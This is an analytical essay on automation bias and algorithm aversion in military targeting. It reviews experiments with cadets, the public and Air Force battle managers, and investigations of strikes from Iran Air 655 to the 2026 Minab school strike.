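
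You can learn little from an approval rate alone. An officer who approves 95% of an aid's nominations may be approving them without checking, or the aid may be very good. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance when the advice will be wrong.

The formula also covers only what the analyst should believe, not what he should do. If friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common and the more accurate aid labels one "enemy", the probability that the label is right is 73%. That is well below the 90% threshold that applied when a wrong attack was nine times as bad as a missed threat, so he could accept the label and still be right to advise against firing.

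### Cadets and the public

The most relevant experiment on future officers comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The people in the public sample were all 25 or younger and had attended university. The test went as follows:

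1. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They then did ten rounds with partly obscured images and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The last five rounds were harder, and some of those images hid one feature completely.
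3. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.
4. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep it or change it.

Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the easier rounds, because participants in those rounds could check the advice by comparing the image with a guide.

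| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages in each column differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials in the table, including the half or so where the advice was correct and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted figures come from a regression on wrong-advice trials only. Halving the number of trials gives nearly the same results, 20 ÷ 258 = 7.8% for cadets and 143 ÷ 796 = 18% for the public, so the adjustment for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI makes little difference.

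The 8.3% figure is more useful for estimating how often an officer will accept a wrong recommendation, but it is rather uncertain because it rests on about 20 mistakes. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%, and the public's is 15.0% to 21.3%.

### Did they really reject 45% of good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. I doubt that the 45% shows this.

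The paper says it counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials seems too large for that. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the cadet. The table lists 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560 trials, and the table lists 1,592.

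If the table includes all those trials, the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and cadets kept their answer in 229 of them, or 89%. In most of those 229, the cadet had presumably identified the aircraft correctly the first time and already agreed with the machine, so keeping the answer was not a sign of aversion to its advice.

The cadets' 77% accuracy in the practice rounds allows a rough estimate of how often they accepted advice that contradicted their first answer. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate, about 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice began with a wrong answer, and cadets switched in 29 of them, or about half. In the trials with wrong advice, about 199 began with a right answer, and cadets abandoned it in 20, or 10%. Time pressure probably lowered their first-answer accuracy. If it was 60%, they accepted 28% of the correct advice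 that contradicted them and 13% of the wrong advice that did. Under either assumption, they missed many chances to correct a mistake but could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

The public may not have distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. If 65% of their first answers were right, they accepted about 28% of the advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was correct.

### Why the cadets did better

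Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and West Point's teaching about AI make cadets better judges of machine advice, but accept that they cannot prove it. About 14% of the cadets answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.28% of the 9,000 people in the original public study. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. However, a larger share of cadets than of the public found AI exciting.

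A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50%. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to reject advice from a system that has supposedly been extensively tested. By the formula above, a guesser who believed the AI was right 90% of the time should have expected it to be right in 89% of their disagreements. The advice was actually right half the time, so following it barely lowered a guesser's accuracy on average, and it seems harsh to call doing so a bias.

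The gap between the groups remains after the regression controls for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill and probably an even worse measure of effort. The same regression also provides little support for the education theory, since participants who knew more about AI were not detectably less likely to follow wrong advice.

Other features of the comparison make it hard to say what caused the gap. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had spread widely. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of a participant's first answer, but people who have seen a chatbot invent things may treat a second opinion from an "AI" differently. The cadets were 72% male, against 43% of the public. The cadets were also volunteers. Of the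 529 invited from a compulsory international relations course, fewer than half finished the survey. Those who finished got a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, whether or not their answers were right.

Nobody in either group was tired or frightened, or had to live with killing someone. The test also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice gave only one answer, so there was nothing to compare it with.

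### What the label does

Telling cadets that the adviser had undergone extensive testing nearly doubled how often they changed their answer, from 4.6% to 8.5%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human hardly mattered (6.5% and 6.1%). Neither factor made much difference among the public, who switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time at the two levels of testing, and 12.1% and 11.1% of the time with an AI and a human adviser. These rates include the harder rounds. In Kahn and colleagues' summary statistics, overall switching is about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the differences between conditions are safer to use than the rates themselves.

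Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of "justified confidence", which West Point tries to teach. The response was reasonable given what the experimenters told them. But the experimenters had made the adviser described as well tested wrong exactly as often as the other one, so the cadets who believed the description gained nothing from it. An officer in a headquarters is in a similar position, because he usually has to take a supplier's or a superior's word for how well an aid works. If that description is wrong, he may do worse by paying attention to it than by ignoring it.

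The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), of 9,000 adults in the United States, China, Russia and six other countries. In the full sample, the description did matter, and people switched more often when they thought the adviser was highly competent. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also affected the results.

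The study's main finding is that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. If this pattern holds for soldiers, a one-hour briefing on AI could make some of them worse at judging its advice, by moving them from mild suspicion to overconfidence. The pattern might also explain why the regression on cadets showed no effect of AI knowledge, because a straight-line test can miss a relationship that rises and then flattens or falls.

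The curve has two limitations, though. The researchers measured people's knowledge but did not assign it, so those who had learned about AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the upper end of the curve mostly reflects people who had used AI products or heard a lot about them, not people who understood them.

### When the evidence has gone

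*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants played drone operators who had to identify targets as enemies or civilians from briefly shown images, then decide whether to kill. A robot gave its opinion after each participant's first answer. It disagreed at random, so its opinion was worthless. In both experiments, participants still reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, which substantially reduced their accuracy.

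It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a more human-like robot earned only slightly more trust. The task more likely explains the gap between this result and the cadets' 8%. A cadet could look at the wing tip again, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to weigh against a confident second opinion, so giving way was less foolish than it looks. Many real aids put officers in the same position as Holbrook's participants, because a score built from thousands of phone records contains nothing they can check by looking.

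A third experiment suggests aversion to machine advice. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes the experiment, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants received information from either human intelligence officers or a decision-support system, then decided whether to approve strikes. They approved more strikes when the information came from humans, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias.

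His summary gives no sample size or approval rates, so it is hard to know how large the difference was. The comparison also cannot show whether participants relied on the system the right amount. Suppose they approved 60% of the strikes proposed by the system and 70% of those proposed by officers, when a careful reviewer would have approved 30%. They would have trusted the system less than they trusted the officers, but still far too much. The result does count against the idea that people give a recommendation special authority because it comes from a computer.

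### Older experiments with combat aids

Psychologists were studying such aids long before machine learning became common in targeting. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a "sensor-to-shooter" task of deciding which enemy units to engage. Some versions of the aid only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a decision. Reliable aids of both kinds made people faster. When an aid that was usually right made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if the aid recommended decisions than if it only organised information. When the aid was less reliable, mistakes by either kind reduced accuracy.

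This matters when a designer chooses between a map with marked vehicles and a ranked list of strikes. The list saves more work but gives the officer less reason to look at the underlying information, so he is less likely to notice when the top entry is wrong. The study had 18 participants, so it gives only a rough idea of how large this effect is.

A typical combat identification aid queries vehicles or soldiers much as air defences query aircraft, and reports "unknown" if it does not get the right reply. The target may then be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment has a flat battery. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, found that participants deciding whether to shoot used the "unknown" answers more appropriately when the experimenters told them how reliable the aid was than when they had to guess.

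### The Air Force's exercises

The US Air Force has been comparing people with machines in a series of exercises in Las Vegas, most of them called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The exercises use trained battle managers instead of students or the public. Software companies watch the crews, build tools for them in about two weeks, and then compare how the crews do with and without the tools.

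After the first DASH in 2025, the official leading the programme claimed that machine support had made decisions both faster and better, as Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Later exercises produced some figures:

| Exercise | Task | People alone | Machine or people with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a known target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
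| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | Several of these steps together | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in that time, according to one officer |

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* states that the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as the people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to the algorithm would apparently have raised this above 90%.

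Major General Robert Claude, who took part, was less enthusiastic. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said it could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon and overlook cloud in the way. He expected that a human would need to check the options for the foreseeable future.

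It is not obvious how that human would keep up. At 10 seconds each, checking 6,000 options would take nearly 17 hours, and at 70% validity about 1,800 of them would be bad. In practice, an officer would look at the first few options for each target and pick one. The exercise would then need to measure how often those options were bad and how often the officer noticed, rather than the overall validity rate.

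*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports much better figures for the machines in DASH 3. But the 97% is for the best of the tools that seven teams built, while the 48% seems to describe human crews in general. Picking the best of several tools after the test makes the machines look better. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which staff added by hand as scripted airfield closures and delays. This omission matters because cloud was Claude's example of what the earlier software had missed. Henley quotes the programme's director as saying that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output from the AI.

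The operators came to trust the tools more as the exercise went on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. That attitude seems healthy, but only if she would also have spotted a plan that was badly wrong.

An earlier exercise, in June 2025, came closest to a proper comparison of judgements. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) describes how a Maven application made recommendations to teams attacking moving or newly found targets. The teams made their own choices without relying on the tool, and observers recorded where those choices differed from its recommendations. The organisers said they had cared more about accuracy than quantity, but the release does not report how many disagreements there were or whether the teams or the tool were right.

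In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in a larger exercise, MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain as the source for the claim of five or six taskings. The captain also mentions "accurate options" but gives no comparison of accuracy. The programme's director told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis of the data was continuing. Part of the operators' job was to find faults in the tools, and the developers sat behind them. People ordered to look for mistakes will probably find more of them than a tired crew that wants to finish its shift.

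Another DASH followed in July 2026, this time with specialists analysing the operators' workload, according to a caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. In ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the exercise's lead researcher says that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. That would be useful if operators used the attention to check the recommendations, but they could equally well use it on more targets.

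None of these published accounts gives the rate at which operators accepted bad recommendations. The Air Force could easily measure it by inserting a few deliberately bad ones, such as an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and counting how many crews approved them. It may have done so privately. The public figures from the exercises are evidence that the tools are fast and sometimes good, but they provide little evidence about automation bias.

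### What makes people lean on the machine

A reliable aid can make its users less careful. *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2016), a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 97 good plans in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. But a more accurate aid can still let fewer errors through. If an aid is wrong 30% of the time and users catch four fifths of its mistakes, 6% of its recommendations get through as errors. If it is wrong 3% of the time and users catch nothing, 3% do. The second aid still needs some other protection against its rare mistakes, because its users no longer provide any.

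Workload has a similar effect, and targeting staff nearly always have other tasks besides watching the automation. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, found that people were good at noticing automation failures when watching the automation was their only task, but poor at it when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

The evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on the aid is weak. Kahn and colleagues gave participants 7 or 10 seconds, but they made the images harder in the same experiment, and their published comparisons do not separate the effects of time and difficulty. An officer with 20 seconds will probably rely on the aid more than one with an hour, if only because he cannot do the checking that would lead him to disagree, but how much more is unknown.

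It also matters whether people form an opinion before they see the advice. In all the experiments where people changed an answer, they had given one before seeing the advice, and Kahn and colleagues even reminded them of it. That gives people a position to defend. A real image-recognition system usually puts its box on the screen before the analyst has formed an opinion, so he never finds out that he would have disagreed. The 8% for cadets may therefore understate how often officers would follow wrong advice from such a system. Answering first could also do harm, if an officer commits himself to a wrong answer and confirmation bias leads him to dismiss correct advice.

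### Which remedies work?

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. The comparison between West Point cadets and the public, which will often be cited in favour of training, cannot isolate the effect of training because people were not randomly assigned to West Point.

In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested training more directly, using a simulated cockpit. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, but not errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine failed to mention. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This is discouraging for armies that rely on a second person to catch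 errors, at least when both people are looking at the same screen.

In a companion study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias. An army could easily introduce this kind of accountability, but it would probably increase the bias if officers expected trouble only for overruling the machine.

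Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations, which have had mixed results in other studies. Participants least liked the designs that worked best. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, which is very different from choosing targets, but soldiers under pressure seem at least as likely to switch off a step that annoys them.

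Aversion needs different treatment. Kahn and colleagues argue that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other, which seems right even if their measure of aversion is doubtful. More detail removed the gap between human and machine sources in Shereshevsky's experiment, and stating the aid's reliability helped in the combat identification study. Both remedies give people better grounds for a decision rather than instructions to trust more or less. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier Pentagon test who turned off his AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him, which was the right decision if the assistant really was dangerous.

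### Do officers merely approve?

Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars repeat the "rubber stamp" assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He has a point, because people in these experiments did not approve everything. Cadets rejected more than nine in ten wrong recommendations when they could see the answer for themselves, and participants in his study were warier of the machine than of human officers.

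However, the experiments mostly leave out the conditions that worry the lawyers. No participant had a list of thousands of names, a commander demanding more targets, or permission to skip the underlying intelligence, as officers said they had with Lavender. Holbrook's study comes closest, because its participants could not check the machine's advice, and they usually gave way to it. I expect officers to defer a great deal under conditions like Lavender's and much less when they have an image, some time and a reason to disagree. Lawyers who treat deference as a fixed human trait are therefore probably wrong. It is probably also a mistake to take the cadets' result as reassurance about a system that works so differently from the test.

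Some deference to a machine comes from following instructions rather than from bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error belongs to the senior officers who wrote the procedures. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they also suggest that early reports of officers approving Lavender's targets within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. When the procedures are at fault, training the officer at the screen would not help much, because he is doing what they tell him to do.

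A high volume of nominations can also cancel out the benefit of careful review. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. He mainly worries that armies will attack many more lawful targets, but a higher volume can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose 10% of the nominations are wrong in both cases. If officers approve every wrong nomination from the human process, they make 10 wrongful attacks a year. If they approve only 8% of the AI system's wrong nominations, roughly as the cadets did, they still make about 146 a year at 50 nominations a day.

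## What have investigations of real strikes found?

Investigators of a real strike start from the deaths and have to work out where the mistake came from, whereas experimenters know when a machine's advice is wrong because they planted the mistake. A sensor or program may have given a wrong output from correct inputs (a machine error), the machine may have worked as designed on a wrong record or setting (a data error), or people may have misread, ignored or overtrusted the machine. Few strikes involve only one of these. Many of the investigators belonged to the armed forces that fired.

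### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks, identification queries and displays. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, the Navy's leaders had feared for weeks that Aegis would get the blame. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) largely cleared the system. Aegis had recorded its data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare them with what the crew remembered.

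| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Identification reply | A "Mode III" code, a type that civil and military aircraft both use | Also a "Mode II" code, a type that military aircraft use |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, over 3 miles from its centre line | Off the line that airliners normally flew |
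| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 fighter |

The F-14 label came from an awkward query device, used in a hurry. Fogarty's team reconstructed the likely sequence:

1. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared, and queried its identity.
2. His device accepted replies only from a small area, which did not move with the selected aircraft. He left that area over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.
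3. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. Its code was one that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.
4. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the track on the large screens.

The official report concludes that the operator's separate device showed a Mode II code at least once, though he was wrong about which aircraft had sent it. Snopes, however, says that no console showed a Mode II reply, which is true of the main system's record of the airliner.

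The altitude mistake is harder to explain. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Fogarty's team suggested that he might have confused the aircraft's range, which was falling, with its altitude. The large screens could not show altitude, so senior officers had to look down at a small readout and compare successive numbers. The officer advising the captain on air defence didn't look at his. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

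Navy medical specialists called the petty officer's mistake "scenario fulfillment", a severe form of confirmation bias. He was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, so he unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Three colleagues also believed the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that belief independently. If they had heard it from him, the captain had one mistaken report instead of four.

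The wrong speed may have come from another aircraft. The timeline shows that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and that 4474 then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships, but someone may still have read the speed for 4474 instead of 4131.

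The crew's experience also gave them a misleading prior. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two (1.3%) were airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. Ships challenged aircraft that already looked threatening, so anyone who took 1.3% as the prior chance of an airliner and then adjusted it for a threatening course would have counted the course twice. Even so, an officer on the Vincennes stood up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had judged the same aircraft harmless.

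The reviewers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the captain would probably have fired anyway. His ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was approaching without answering warnings, and he had less than five minutes to decide. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more likely. The captain had declined to fire at 20 miles when there were no electronic emissions to confirm an attack, so he was evidently still weighing evidence.

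Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. The case is therefore an odd example of automation bias, because the crew should have trusted the machine more, at least about altitude. Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his statements that the airliner was diving, was flying at more than 500 mph and had left its corridor.

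### The Patriot losses of 2003

The crew of a Patriot air defence battery made the opposite mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Patriot's software classifies an approaching object by comparing its speed, height and flight path with stored criteria. It works much like a classification tree and does not account for how rare each kind of object is. The Tornado was descending towards the battery as it returned to base in Kuwait, and its path fitted the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

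A British board of inquiry found that the missile criteria were too broad. They were designed to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the battery needed to recognise only the few that Iraq might have. The software correctly applied rules that were badly chosen for that war. The board also found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. They lacked a full communications link to their headquarters, so they could not easily get a second opinion. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

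In the F/A-18 case, the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later compared the number of coalition sorties during the war, about 41,000, with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries had to engage. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its missile warnings would have been right. Crews who expected heavy missile attacks had some reason to act on a warning at once, but doing so was dangerous with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

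### Kabul, August 2021

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a useful comparison because no classifier is known to have been involved. Officials said it had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs, but The New York Times found that it had killed ten members of one Afghan family.

Three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US forces were expecting a second attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours, interpreted the driver's ordinary errands as preparations for an attack, and then struck it. The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias, together with mistakes in carrying out the operation and breakdowns in communication. He found no violation of the law of war.

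Small errors of interpretation can accumulate over eight hours of surveillance, even though watching a car for that long should make a mistake less likely. To use invented figures, suppose the car had a 1% chance of being the attacker's, and the analysts saw five events, such as the driver loading containers. If each event was only 1.2 times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent driver, the probability would rise to about 2.5%. Analysts who expected an attack and treated each event as 3 times as likely for an attacker would put the probability at about 71%. They would also feel more certain the longer they watched. The inspector general recommended giving someone the job of challenging the team's interpretation, which is sensible provided that person isn't under the same pressure to agree.

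### Barisha, 2019

An accurate detector can also lead a team to attack the wrong people. Maven found the farm workers' vehicle near Barisha in Syria while US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, about 300 metres away. Most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. Shabibi reports that the commander on the ground then called in an attack on the vehicle. Two of the three farm workers in it died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

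Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The US military had rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

According to the published facts, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and people mistook it for a threat. But Maven affected the outcome if the commander would not otherwise have known about the vehicle. A detector that finds more objects gives people more chances to misjudge one. Investigators would need to know what the commander saw on the screen, what else he was told, and how long he had to decide.

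### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. This strike has the most evidence about a modern decision aid, though much of it is second-hand.

Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final figure of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Earlier figures were higher. Military Times cited UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 deaths, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175.

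The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website, but the US target database still listed the site as a military facility.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Government auditors criticised its long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and its automated replacement is years late.

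The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall had been standing for at least three years and the analyst was already recording changes. The New Indian Express, relying mainly on Bloomberg's reporting, says a playground and sports markings had been visible for years. So the old pictures probably contained signs of a school, and their age alone doesn't explain why nobody recognised it. A reviewer who already believed the site was a base may have interpreted the wall as a change to the base.

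### A thousand targets in a few days

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. If they had three days and worked 24 hours a day, an office that had to see every target would have had just over four minutes for each.

On paper, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all took part in reviewing the Minab site. Pentagon investigators reportedly found that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. More reviewers help only if they use different evidence. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records and that each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing each one. If they check independently, fewer than one of the 20 gets through on average (20 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.6). If all five only confirm that the plan matches the same database, all 20 get through.

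US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, vetted this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. A full team might still have missed the error, since ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days. But they would at least have been looking for civilians, and an internet search might have been enough to reveal the error. The other reviewers mostly had to decide whether a military target was ready to strike.

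### What staff expected from Maven

Bloomberg's September account of the unpublished inquiry also describes an error that involves AI directly. Officials quoted in Hindustan Times said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

If that is right, they made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 targets have outdated records. An officer who thinks that Maven catches 90% of such records, without false alarms, will believe that only 5 remain among the targets it hasn't flagged. If Maven doesn't check for outdated records at all, all 50 remain. The absence of a warning is then no evidence that a record is current, but the officer can't tell this from the screen.

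People in the laboratory studies missed things that a machine did not flag, so this kind of mistake would be expected. But the evidence that it happened at Minab comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry, and they have not said how many staff held this belief or whether any of them handled the school.

### Was it the humans or the software?

Early accounts blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a target list the US had compiled over decades, so no algorithm needed to discover it. Analysts had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software could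 have compared old and new images.

Perhaps it could have, but Albergotti also reports that staff would normally request such a comparison only after noticing an anomaly. The 2019 note, which was reported later, also complicates the claim that humans missed the school. One analyst did notice the changes, but the organisation's software had no way to pass the warning to the people choosing targets.

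Bloomberg's account is compatible with much of this. Both accounts say that the information about the site was wrong, and neither says that Maven mistook a picture of a school for a barracks. They differ over whether staff would have checked more carefully without the software. "Overreliance on AI" is a human error too, although people can't make it without AI to rely on. The wider claim that AI picked the targets doesn't establish whether Maven put the school on the target list. Maven reportedly helped to prioritise targets for the campaign, so it could have moved the school up the list after someone else had added it.

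Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair defence against the charge that the software malfunctioned, if nobody had asked for a tool that checks old intelligence. But it doesn't explain why staff thought Maven would do the checking. Their training material, the contract and Palantir's briefings would probably show whether staff misunderstood the product or someone had oversold it.

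A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that the company considers such a check feasible and that Maven lacked at least part of it in February, though it isn't an admission of fault. The tools would need testing on targets whose records are known to be wrong. Otherwise staff may trust them, too, without knowing whether they catch such errors.

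Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for it. If he is right, the commander had a duty to verify the targets but may not have had enough trained people to do it.

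### The unpublished inquiry

The inquiry began in March. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, says the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for several months, but the defence secretary's advisers wanted to hold it until at least after the 3 November elections. Officially, the investigation was still going on. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. This requirement would have little effect if the Pentagon kept calling the report incomplete.

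A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding, and this finding concerns whether the attacks were lawful, not how Maven affected them.

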